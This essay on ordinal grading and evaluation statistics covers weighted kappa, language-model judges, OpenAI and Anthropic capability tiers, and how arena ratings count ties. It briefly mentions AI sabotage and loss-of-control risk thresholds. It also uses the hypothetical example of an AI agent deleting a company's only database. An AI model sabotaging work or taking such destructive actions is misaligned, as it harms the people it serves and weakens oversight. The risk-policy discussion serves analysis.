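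Rare grades also cause problems for kappa. *Exposía* (2026), which covers the assessment of students' research proposals and peer feedback, reports Krippendorff's alpha but adds a measure without any correction for chance, because the correction can mislead when most grades are the same. This measure, raw quadratic agreement, is 1 minus the squared error divided by the square of the scale's span, averaged over all items. It is reasonable when nearly every student deserves the same mark, but risky for incidents. Suppose 95 of 100 incidents belong at level 1 and five at level 4. One judge puts all of them at level 1, and another finds three of the five severe incidents and raises three false alarms. Only the second judge is useful, but both have a raw agreement of 0.95. Their kappas are 0 and 0.52.

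An evaluator who knows how serious each kind of error is can set the weights in weighted kappa to match, for example by penalizing a grade that is too low more than one that is too high. The standard weights are a default for evaluators who haven't decided this, and it is often worth deciding before comparing judges.

### Language models as graders

Studies that use language models to grade answers now often report weighted kappa. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two annotators and a language model graded 20 tasks from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.836 by unweighted kappa and 0.903 by quadratic kappa. The model's quadratic kappa with the two annotators was 0.887 and 0.880, almost as high as theirs with each other. Comparing the model's scores with the unweighted 0.836 would make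 the model seem to agree with the annotators more than they agree with each other. Twenty tasks are a small sample for such a close comparison.

Comparing unweighted and quadratic kappa helps show how large the disagreements between graders are. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge of 100 comments on computer code. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's unweighted kappa with human grades was 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity. The quadratic values were substantially higher, so most of the disagreements were probably small. Small disagreements matter less to a user who wants an approximate grade than to one who discards every comment below a fixed cutoff, because one point can then decide whether a comment is kept.

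In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, in which 54 language models graded how well 1,994 answers matched a reference answer, giving full, half or no credit. They compared the models' grades with those of three experts. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 models passed. Correlation doesn't detect consistent harshness, so they then used kappa. In their example, a judge whose scores are always 0.3 too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

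After the second step, 27 models were in the top tier. A model qualified if its average kappa with the experts was no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average kappa with each other. That standard deviation comes from only three numbers, because three experts form three pairs. The tier's size also depends on the cutoff, with 18 models at half a standard deviation and 33 at 1.96. GPT-4.1 has a kappa of 0.792, below the stated human average of 0.801, yet its z-score is positive, so the z-scores must use a lower human average. The result that correlation lets through some poor graders is convincing, but the exact membership of the top tier is not.

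Han and colleagues used quadratic weights to measure agreement among the experts, but the formula they give for the judges is unweighted, so a model that gives half credit to a fully correct answer loses as much as one that gives none. This matters less with three grades than with five or ten, but it still penalises caution.

The grades a judge is compared with can matter as much as the weights. Many studies combine several human grades into one and compare the judge with the result. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that combining grades removes noise from the target, while the human baseline usually compares one noisy rater with another. For example, if three people and a judge each have an independent 80% chance of choosing the right one of two grades, two people agree with each other 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the majority of the three people 74% of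 the time. The judge therefore looks more accurate than a person even though their accuracy is the same.

The remedy is to treat the judge as one more rater. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* compares the average ordinal alpha between pairs of people with the average between the judge and each person. For the structure of a proposed law, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a quadratic kappa of 0.84 between its judge and the combined grades of five experts, and of 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts. Across all three qualities graded, the judge's kappa with individual experts ranges from 0.66 to 0.88. The judge still does well in this comparison, which is fairer than comparing it with the combined grades.

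### How severity weights create an order

Weights convert graded errors into a single score. Suppose one translation has a single major error and another has six minor ones, each counting as 1 penalty point. The first translation ranks higher if a major error counts as 5 points, ties if it counts as 6, and ranks lower if it counts as 10.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the scheme behind the expert translation scores in the earlier sections. In the version the translation workshop adopted, the penalty is 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. It is only 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too bad to count as a translation. The Google researchers who chose these values tried major weights from 1 to 10 and settled on 5 because it kept the ranking of translation systems stable while still separating them. That is a good statistical reason, but it doesn't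 show that readers would accept five minor errors to avoid one major error.

Without weights, the two grades still order some translations. Let M be the number of major errors, m the number of minor ones, and W and w their weights. The score can be written in two ways:

W × M + w × m = (W − w) × M + w × (M + m)

If all we know is that a major error (weight W) is worse than a minor one (weight w), W − w and w can be any positive numbers. One translation is then worse than another under every choice of weights only if it has at least as many major errors and at least as many errors in total, and at least one of these two counts is higher. For example, a translation with one major and five minor errors is worse than one with six minor errors. But a translation with one major error and no others can't be ranked against the one with six minor errors, because it has more major errors but fewer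 errors in total.

Choosing weights turns this partial order into a ranking with ties. An evaluator could choose a range of weights instead. If a major error is worth between 5 and 10 minor ones, it is worse than four minor errors and less bad than eleven, and only the cases in between are left unordered. This seems more honest than a single weight when people disagree about how bad a major error is, and it leaves far fewer pairs unordered than using no weights.

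### Severity with several dimensions

Severity often combines how much harm an event does, how likely it is to happen again, and whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose an evaluator grades all three from 1 to 3, where 3 is the worst. An AI agent that deletes a small company's only database gets 2 for harm, 1 for likelihood and 3 for irreversibility. A chatbot that often gives customers wrong refund advice gets 1, 3 and 1. Neither event is at least as bad as the other on all three dimensions, so they are incomparable.

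A common shortcut is to multiply harm by likelihood. This gives 2 for the database and 3 for the chatbot, so the chatbot ranks as worse. Multiplying by irreversibility as well gives 6 and 3, so the database ranks as worse. Neither product is justified, because multiplication requires meaningful distances between grades, and ordinal grades give only an order.

Each added dimension reduces the number of pairs that can be ordered. If the d dimensions are independent and have no ties, the probability that one of two random items is worse on all of them is 2^(1 − d), which is 50% for two dimensions and 25% for three. Real dimensions of severity tend to rise together, so more pairs will be ordered in practice. Still, a scheme with many dimensions and no rule for trading them off will leave many pairs unordered.

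The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws, grades both how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. One flaw might let anyone on the internet read all of a system's confidential data but change nothing. Another might let a person who already has an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. The first flaw is easier to exploit and the second does more damage, so the grades leave them unordered. CVSS nevertheless gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10:

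| | Remote flaw, data exposed | Local flaw, full control |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| CVSS 4.0 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

The two versions order the same two flaws differently. Both versions rate both flaws as High, which is probably as much as the grades justify. Version 4.0 also lets users record whether a system can recover after an attack, but this doesn't affect the score, so a team that cares about reversibility has to look at it separately.

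Another way to combine dimensions is to set a minimum for each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this to decide which dangerous capabilities the company tracks most closely. The risk from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability has to meet all five conditions, so extreme severity can't make up for the lack of a plausible route to harm. This avoids having to weight the dimensions, but it only divides capabilities into two groups. It doesn't rank a severe, reversible risk against a less severe, irreversible one.

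Even a minimum threshold can imply an exchange rate between different kinds of harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Either is enough, so the definition puts two very different kinds of harm in the same category.

### Capability tiers

OpenAI rates its models separately in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still describes it as the foundation of its approach. These are the ratings of four recent models:

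| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

The first rating comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, the second from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the last two from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The four models happen to form a weak order, because no model is rated higher than another in one area and lower in a different area. GPT-6.2 Astra is at the top, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are tied in the middle, and GPT-5.6 Sol is at the bottom.

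This may not continue. A model trained for laboratory work could be High in biology and below High in cybersecurity, while a model trained for programming could be the reverse, which would make the two incomparable. They would tie if we compared their highest tiers, or if we added up their tiers with 0 for below High, 1 for High and 2 for Critical, but neither tie would mean that the models are equally dangerous.

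The two rules can also rank two models in opposite orders. A model that is Critical in cybersecurity and below High elsewhere has a maximum of 2 and a sum of 2. A model that is High in all three areas has a maximum of 1 and a sum of 3. The first model therefore ranks as more dangerous by the maximum but less dangerous by the sum. Among the real models, the three that are Critical in cybersecurity tie by the maximum, while GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above the other two by the sum.

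For most purposes OpenAI doesn't need such a rule, because each rating has its own consequences. A High rating in any area requires strong security controls. In biology and chemistry it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity it requires the same misuse safeguards, plus others for large-scale use inside the company, to prevent the model from acting on its own in ways its developers didn't intend. So the programming model would face more kinds of requirements than the laboratory model, even though each has one High rating. This is a sensible way to use a partial order, because the safeguards depend on the separate ratings and nobody has to decide which model is worse overall.

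Using the same tier names for different kinds of capability can still mislead readers, because there is no common unit for comparing them. According to OpenAI, a Critical biological capability could cause millions of deaths. One definition of Critical self-improvement is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

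A model can also be rated High without having demonstrated the capability. OpenAI used four tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could help novices create known biological threats, and the model passed the indicative threshold on three. One of those three tested practical laboratory knowledge. The model answered 63% of its questions correctly, below the 80% threshold, and passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the result to 90%. OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution, which is reasonable when underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. However, this policy means that two models rated High may differ in whether they can do what the tier describes.

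Uncertainty can also leave a model between tiers for a time. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company strengthened its security while testing continued, and by September 3 it had settled on Critical. Until then, Astra's rating was in effect an interval from High to Critical, so only a model clearly below High could have been ranked under it with confidence.

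Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, ranked models on a single scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Any two models can be compared by level on such a scale, but Anthropic gradually abandoned it. From October 2024 the levels referred only to sets of safeguards, not to models, so that particular capabilities could trigger particular protections. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define each level's tests in advance, on the grounds that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

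The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, uses ASLs only to describe existing protections. For future models it has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- being in a position to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe
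- automating, or dramatically speeding up, the work of large research teams

The measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at these thresholds also form a partial order. For new weapons, it recommends stricter versions of the protections against known weapons. For automated research, it recommends stricter versions of both the weapons protections and the sabotage protections. But the protections against known weapons and those against sabotage can't be ranked by strictness, because the first mainly keep outsiders from misusing or stealing a model, while the second limit and monitor what the model itself does.

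Anthropic has trouble placing models too. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It has since revised the threshold twice. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

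Tiers from different companies are even harder to compare. OpenAI's High tier for biology measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns well-funded teams, and its suggested baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For AI research, OpenAI's High tier requires a model to be as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, while Anthropic's threshold requires it to replace the entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate progress. A model could easily meet the first definition and not the second, so an OpenAI model rated High may be weaker than an Anthropic model below its company's threshold.

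Even within one company, whether two models are comparable depends on which risk areas are counted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, has risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Two models that are comparable in the three areas of the older framework could become incomparable once manipulation is included, even if neither model changes.

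## What a tie vote means

A capability tier comes with a written definition, so readers can check what two models in the same tier have in common. A tie vote often comes with no definition at all. In an arena, people compare two systems' answers to the same prompt, and the organisers turn the votes into ratings. Someone who votes for a tie may mean at least five different things:

| What the voter means | Relation between the answers |
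|---|---|
| Both are good | Same grade, though one may still be better |
| Both are bad | Same grade, though one may still be less bad |
| There is no visible difference | Equal, or too close for this voter to tell apart |
| Each is better in a different way | Incomparable |
| The voter can't decide | Unknown |

"No visible difference" is the closest to saying the two answers are equal, and it is most convincing when both models give the same short answer to a factual question. With longer answers, the voter may have missed a difference. "Both good" and "both bad" are coarse grades, like severity levels. A voter who can't decide has given no judgment, so that vote is closer to missing data than to a tie.

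Evaluators could use the small improvement argument from the first section to tell whether tied answers are equal or incomparable, for example by asking whether fixing one typo in the first answer would break the tie.

Some instructions use one label for nearly all of these meanings. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and eight language models compare versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They told the models to choose "Tie" if the versions were equally good or similarly flawed, if the difference was minor, subjective or unclear, or if the model was uncertain. The human annotators' form lists "Tie" without these rules. A person and a model may therefore both choose "Tie" for different reasons.

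### Better in different ways

Incomparable answers are probably common. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. The main comparison excluded two models with a strong position bias. When two of the remaining judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner.

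In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer about insight found plan A more insightful. On these two attributes alone, the plans are incomparable, so a judge can only pick a winner by deciding how much weight to give each attribute. Cao and colleagues estimated the weights that best predict each judge's overall choices. These weights were stable for each judge but differed substantially between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61.

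The 85.9% probably overstates the agreement, because it includes only comparisons in which each judge's verdict stayed the same after the two responses swapped places. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes. When judges picked different overall winners, they agreed on final-answer correctness in 66.0% of comparisons and on factual accuracy in 64.2%. When judges disagree about a fact, one of them is wrong, and the answers are comparable.

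Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 selected cases, with 57.6% agreement overall and 92.8% on attributes. That sample is too small to show how often human voters face incomparable answers.

### Both-bad votes

LMArena runs the best-known arena, and its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists four possible outcomes of a vote: a win for either model, a tie, or "both bad". The arena in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also has four options, but it offers "both good" instead of a tie, so a voter who sees two equally mediocre answers has to decide whether they are good or bad.

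A both-bad vote gives information about absolute quality, which ordinary ratings can't represent. If every model improved by the same amount, the differences between their ratings would stay the same, but voters would reject both answers less often. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this information by adding an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength of 1. In its formula, two real models as strong as the imaginary one have a 33% chance of a both-bad vote. If both are nine times as strong, the chance is about 5%.

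LMArena's original rating code treated ties and both-bad votes the same way. In the copy on Hugging Face, either counts as half a win for each model in the Elo ratings. For the default ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry model, the code duplicates every battle and turns either kind of vote into one win for each model. bryanyzhu's *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints part of an LMArena notebook that also treats the two votes alike.

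LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces a newer package that has since replaced that code. The example in the announcement loads the recorded outcomes directly but doesn't show what value the package gives a both-bad vote. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) adapted the package to rank 45 models and counted both-bad votes as ties, so the current leaderboard probably does the same.

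The Stanford AIMS Lab's database of AI measurements has an entry called *Arena 140K*, which scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and either a loss or a both-bad vote as 0. Another entry, *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, has the same numbers of items and models, but its scale lists only losses, ties and wins.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose model A wins 40 of 100 battles against model B and loses 25, while 15 are ties and 20 are both-bad votes. If each ordinary tie counts as half a win, the scores are:

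| Treatment of both-bad votes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Left out | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Loss for both models | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Loss for A only | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Counting a loss for both models is a reasonable way to measure how often each one satisfies users. But standard rating models can't use it, because they treat one model's loss as the other's win. Each row of the Stanford table is a pair of models, so someone who feeds its zeros into a rating model could accidentally give the second model a win that the voter didn't give. B would then overtake A, as in the last row. These errors cancel out on average if the two models are listed in random order, but not if they are listed alphabetically.

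Votes also affect the next comparison when a user continues the conversation. After a win, LMArena gives both of the next models the winning answer as context. After a tie or a both-bad vote, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side, so the next vote compares models that were given different context. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's data come from these later rounds.

### Draws and easy questions

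Most rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong, so it moves their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspected that draws depend more on the question. They used three sets of real votes:

| Dataset | Battles | Systems compared |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 106,000 | 55 text models |
| SearchArena | 24,000 | 13 search agents |
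| VisionArena | 30,000 | 17 models that accept images |

Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws. Tang and colleagues replayed the battles in chronological order, using the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a draw, then updating the ratings after each battle. They predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning differed by less than a set margin, which they tuned on the first 5% of the battles.

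They compared the usual updates with a version that skipped the update after every draw. Draws still counted in the test of accuracy. As a control, they left out the same number of updates at random. These are the average relative changes in accuracy:

| Rating system | Skipping draw updates | Skipping random updates |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
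| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

The control shows that the gain doesn't come merely from making fewer updates. The test also slightly favoured the usual method, because Tang and colleagues chose the margin that worked best with draw updates included. The gain didn't come at the expense of predicting draws, either. At every margin they tried, skipping draw updates gave a better combination of accuracy on draws and accuracy on wins and losses.

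The gains are small in absolute terms, though. On SearchArena, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%, or about 230 more correct predictions out of 22,800. TrueSkill's rose from 46.86% to 46.90%, or about nine more correct predictions.

To find out when draws happen, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the questions in 3,000 LMArena battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were more likely on questions graded 0 for difficulty (a risk ratio of 1.37) and on those graded 0 for subjectivity (1.35). If 35% of battles usually ended in a draw, about 48% would do so at these ratios. This makes sense because most models can answer a very easy question, and an objective question may have only one right answer. Most other grades made no significant difference, but the most subjective questions had fewer draws.

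The difference between two models' ratings barely affected how likely a tie was. Across all 106,000 battles, the risk ratio for a tie stayed close to 1 except in the tenth of battles with the largest rating differences, where it fell to between 0.89 and 0.96.

Another analysis of arena votes, by contrast, suggests that a high tie rate is a sign that two models are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for pairs that were nearly even. Ties also tended to be less common when the winning margin was larger (correlation −0.575).

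The two studies' overall tie rates differ so much that the studies may not count the same votes as ties. Tang and colleagues never mention both-bad votes, and their draws probably include them. Including them would weaken any link between draws and closeness, because a both-bad vote depends on whether either answer was acceptable. It could also hide an effect of difficulty, if easy questions produce more both-good votes and hard ones more both-bad votes. Their finding about very easy questions is therefore more convincing than their finding that closeness hardly matters.

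### Better predictions and truer rankings

Not updating ratings after a draw improved predictions of the next vote, but that doesn't prove it produces a truer ranking. If voters tend to prefer long answers, for example, a rating that rewards length will predict their votes better without measuring quality better.

The experiment also used ratings that change after every battle, whereas LMArena's original code fits its default ratings to all the votes at once. Elo improved the most from skipping draws, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is because Elo doesn't track how uncertain a rating is. Skipping draws may help less with a method that fits all the votes together.

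A more basic problem is that two models can tie on a prompt without being equally good overall. Suppose half of all prompts are so easy that A and B always tie, and A wins 70% of the battles on the other half. Counting ties as half a win gives A a score of 60%, and leaving them out gives 70%. The first score reflects the average user's experience, while the second covers only the prompts where the choice of model makes a difference. Neither is the true score, but the second is more relevant to someone who only asks hard questions.

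Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems take the prompt into account. Frick and colleagues had already built such a system, a language model that predicts how strong each model will be on a given prompt. One version also predicts how likely a tie is on that prompt, so it doesn't have to treat a tie on an easy prompt as a sign that the models are equally strong. This seems better than counting every tie in full or ignoring all ties, if the predictions for individual prompts are accurate.

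### Forced choices and tie options

How often a judge produces a tie depends heavily on how it has to answer. Several recent studies report tie rates for different methods:

- *BayesJudge* (2026) converts people's separate ratings of text summaries into pairwise comparisons.
- *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares a language model's separate scores with its direct choices between two answers.
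- *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asks language models which of two passages is more relevant to a search, and links their ties to preferences that flip when the passages swap places.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) skips the written verdict and reads each model's preference directly from the probabilities of its possible next words.

| Judge and method | Ties |
|---|---|
| People, separate ratings (*BayesJudge*) | 14.7% |
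| Language model, separate scores (*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*) | 66.5% |
| Language model, direct choice (same study) | 3.9% |
| Language models, relevance of passages (*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*) | about 24% to over 45% |
| Language models, word probabilities (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.15% |

The tasks differ, so most of these rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a drop from 66.5% to 3.9% is too large to reflect a change in how many answers are really equal. Most of the ties in the separate scores came from a coarse scale. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied although the reference standard preferred one answer. When the model compared these answers directly, it picked one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

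That result covers only pairs with a better answer. When two answers are about equally good, a forced choice can make one look better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose between two answers and also had them score each answer from 1 to 10. On many questions where the average scores were almost the same, the preferred answer changed often from one run to the next. A single forced choice would have recorded a clear winner on each of these questions. An evaluator can find such cases simply by repeating the comparison, and can then record them as ties.

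But a verdict that flips can also mean that the judge failed to detect a real difference. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, ties became more frequent as the passages became harder to tell apart, even though one passage was still more relevant. Those ties come from a limit of the judge, so it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence that the passages are equally relevant.

A tie option doesn't make a language model consistent either. Ai and colleagues tested whether eight models would pick the same version, or call a tie again, after the two versions swapped places. The models failed to do so in 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the best failed in 24.4%. They predicted whether people would choose A, B or a tie with 44% to 50% accuracy. Some of those errors may arise because the models and people differ on when to call a tie. Training on the human votes raised the accuracy of a much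 smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 37% to 56% on advertisements without a label and from 40% to 51% on labelled ones. The training could have taught it the annotators' preferences, their threshold for a tie, or both.

There is less evidence about people. *BayesJudge* reports that experts tied 15.9% of pairs and crowd workers 13.9%, and concludes that both groups understand the tie option in the same way. But these ties come from converted ratings, so the raters never chose a tie. None of these studies had the same people compare the same pairs with and without a tie option. Without such a test, it is hard to know how many arena ties would become useful preferences under a forced choice and how many would become noise.

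### When raters disagree

A group can also produce a tie that none of its members voted for. If 50 people prefer A and 50 prefer B, each answer gets half the wins, just as it would if all 100 people had voted for a tie. In the first case, either answer disappoints half the users, while in the second, nobody minds which one they get. The average alone doesn't show which case applies.

Raters often disagree in some datasets. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain changes to their code. They rated each message from 0 to 4 for how well it described the change and how well it gave the reason. All six gave the same rating for only 8.5% of messages on describing the change and 21% on giving the reason. For nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

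When language models seem to outperform people on these contested items, part of their advantage comes from how researchers select the items. Choosing items on which certain people disagreed automatically lowers the agreement among those people, but it doesn't automatically lower the agreement of a judge whose ratings weren't used in the selection. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* put a person in the judge's place, and that person had the same kind of advantage on contested code summaries as GPT-4-turbo. Over all items, the best judges from the three original studies agreed with the human ratings less than a held-out person did.

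On some tasks, a single rater would accept more than one rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call these tasks indeterminate. They compare forced choice with a method in which raters mark every rating they find reasonable.

Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 50 would accept either. If 45 of those 50 say yes when they have to choose, the result is 75% yes. If only five do, it is 35%. The same opinions can therefore produce a majority for either answer, depending on how those 50 people choose. A language model that finds the same answers reasonable will still look inaccurate if it chooses between them differently.

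Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The usual validation method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after accounting for indeterminacy. This result comes from one task and five models, so the effect may be much smaller elsewhere. They propose letting raters mark several answers, or adding a "maybe" option to be used whenever both answers are reasonable. Tie votes would be much easier to interpret if the tie button came with an equally clear instruction.

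Several answers can also be equally correct. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give better ones. Some of its prompts have many right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The score gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the differences among the right ones.

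This avoids having to choose a tie threshold. It also separates metrics m2 and m5, which rank the six translations from the earlier sections identically. Both spread the four tied translations over 3 points, but the gap to the next translation is 4 points under m5 and only 1 under m2. However, the method requires knowing in advance which answers are equally correct, which is easy for the colours of the rainbow and much harder for two workout plans.

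## Rating models and their rules for ties

An arena's rating system uses the results of battles to calculate each model's strength, so it needs a rule for how ties count, whatever voters mean by them. Elo has a built-in rule, but Bradley-Terry, the system behind LMArena's leaderboards, does not. Its users have to add one, and their choice can change which model ranks first.

### Elo

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players in the 1960s. Each player has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives A's expected score against B:

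expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76, and a lead of 400 points to 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating.

Suppose a model rated 1200 meets one rated 1000, with K = 32:

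| Result for the favourite | Favourite's change | Opponent's change |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +7.7 | −7.7 |
| Tie | −8.3 | +8.3 |
| Loss | −24.3 | +24.3 |

Elo counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the rating change after a tie is exactly halfway between the changes after a win and a loss. For a favourite rated 200 points above its opponent, a tie lowers its rating slightly more than a win raises it. To stay 200 points ahead, it needs an average score of 0.76. If 40% of its battles are ties, which contribute 0.20, it has to win another 56% and can lose only 4%, which is about 14 wins for every loss.

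The effect of a tie on an Elo rating also depends on when it happens. If two models start at 1000 and the first one wins and then ties, it ends at 1014.5, because it is already the favourite when it ties and so loses points. If the tie comes first, it changes neither rating, and the later win takes the model to 1016. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Elo to rank 16 models but adds Bradley-Terry ratings because of this sensitivity to order.

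LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives two reasons why the research group, which started the arena, replaced Elo with Bradley-Terry. First, the order of games is useful information in chess because players improve and decline, but most AI models stay the same after release. Second, Elo processes one game at a time, while LMSYS had the whole history of battles and could use it all at once. Its Elo ratings had varied so much with the order of the votes that it had been combining the results of 1,000 random orders. The switch hardly changed the ranking but made the confidence intervals more accurate. Because Bradley-Terry assumes that a model doesn't change, the switch also led LMSYS to rate two versions of GPT-4 separately, and their ratings were 49 points apart.

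### Bradley-Terry

Bradley-Terry gives each model a positive strength θ. The probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B)

Under Bradley-Terry, a model with twice its opponent's strength θ wins two thirds of the time. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so any one strength can be set to 1. Taking 400 × log10(θ) and adding a constant gives ratings on the Elo scale, and the Bradley-Terry win probability then becomes Elo's expected score. Both systems therefore relate ratings to results in the same way, but Elo updates its ratings after each battle, whereas Bradley-Terry finds the strengths that make the whole set of results most probable.

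With only two models, if A wins 30 battles against C and loses 10, the best estimate of A's chance of beating C is 0.75, so A is three times as strong as C. With many models, a computer adjusts all the strengths until each model's expected number of wins against its opponents equals its actual number of wins. The strengths can then be used to compare models that have never faced each other in a battle. If A is three times as strong as C and B is twice as strong as C, A should beat B in 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, of their battles.

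The formula gives ties no probability, because the chances of a win and a loss add up to 1. The two common remedies change the data rather than the formula. The drop rule removes ties, and the half-win rule, which LMSYS adopted in 2023, replaces each tie with half a win and half a loss.

Clayton explains in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* that LMSYS's original code duplicated every battle because its standard logistic regression routine accepts only wins and losses. Clayton's version starts by giving every battle the value 0.5, then overwrites those that have a winner. This is much faster, but it counts any vote without a winner as half a win, whatever the voter meant.

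### Three records against one opponent

Suppose models A, B and D each play 100 battles, all against model C:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins/losses | Score (wins + half the ties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 60 | 3.00 | 0.600 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.650 |
| D | 55 | 36 | 9 | 1.53 | 0.595 |

Since C is the only opponent, each model's strength relative to C depends only on its own row. Under the drop rule, that strength is the number of wins divided by the number of losses, so the order is A, B, D. Under the half-win rule, it is the score divided by the remainder, which gives 60/40 = 1.50 for A, 65/35 = 1.86 for B and 59.5/40.5 = 1.47 for D, so the order becomes B, A, D.

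Dropping ties is right if they contain no information about the models' strength, for example if they all come from questions that any model can answer. Scorio, a software library for ranking models, ignores ties when it fits Bradley-Terry strengths. *Model Rankings*, from an arena run by the German research institute MPI-SWS, leaves ties out of its win rates.

One objection is that the rule can base a high rating on very little evidence. A's first place depends on 40 battles, and only its ten losses keep its rating from being higher. A model with 5 wins, no losses and 95 ties against C would have an infinite rating, although nearly everyone who compared the two called it a tie. The half-win rule gives that model a score of 0.525, or 17 Elo points more than C, which seems much more sensible.

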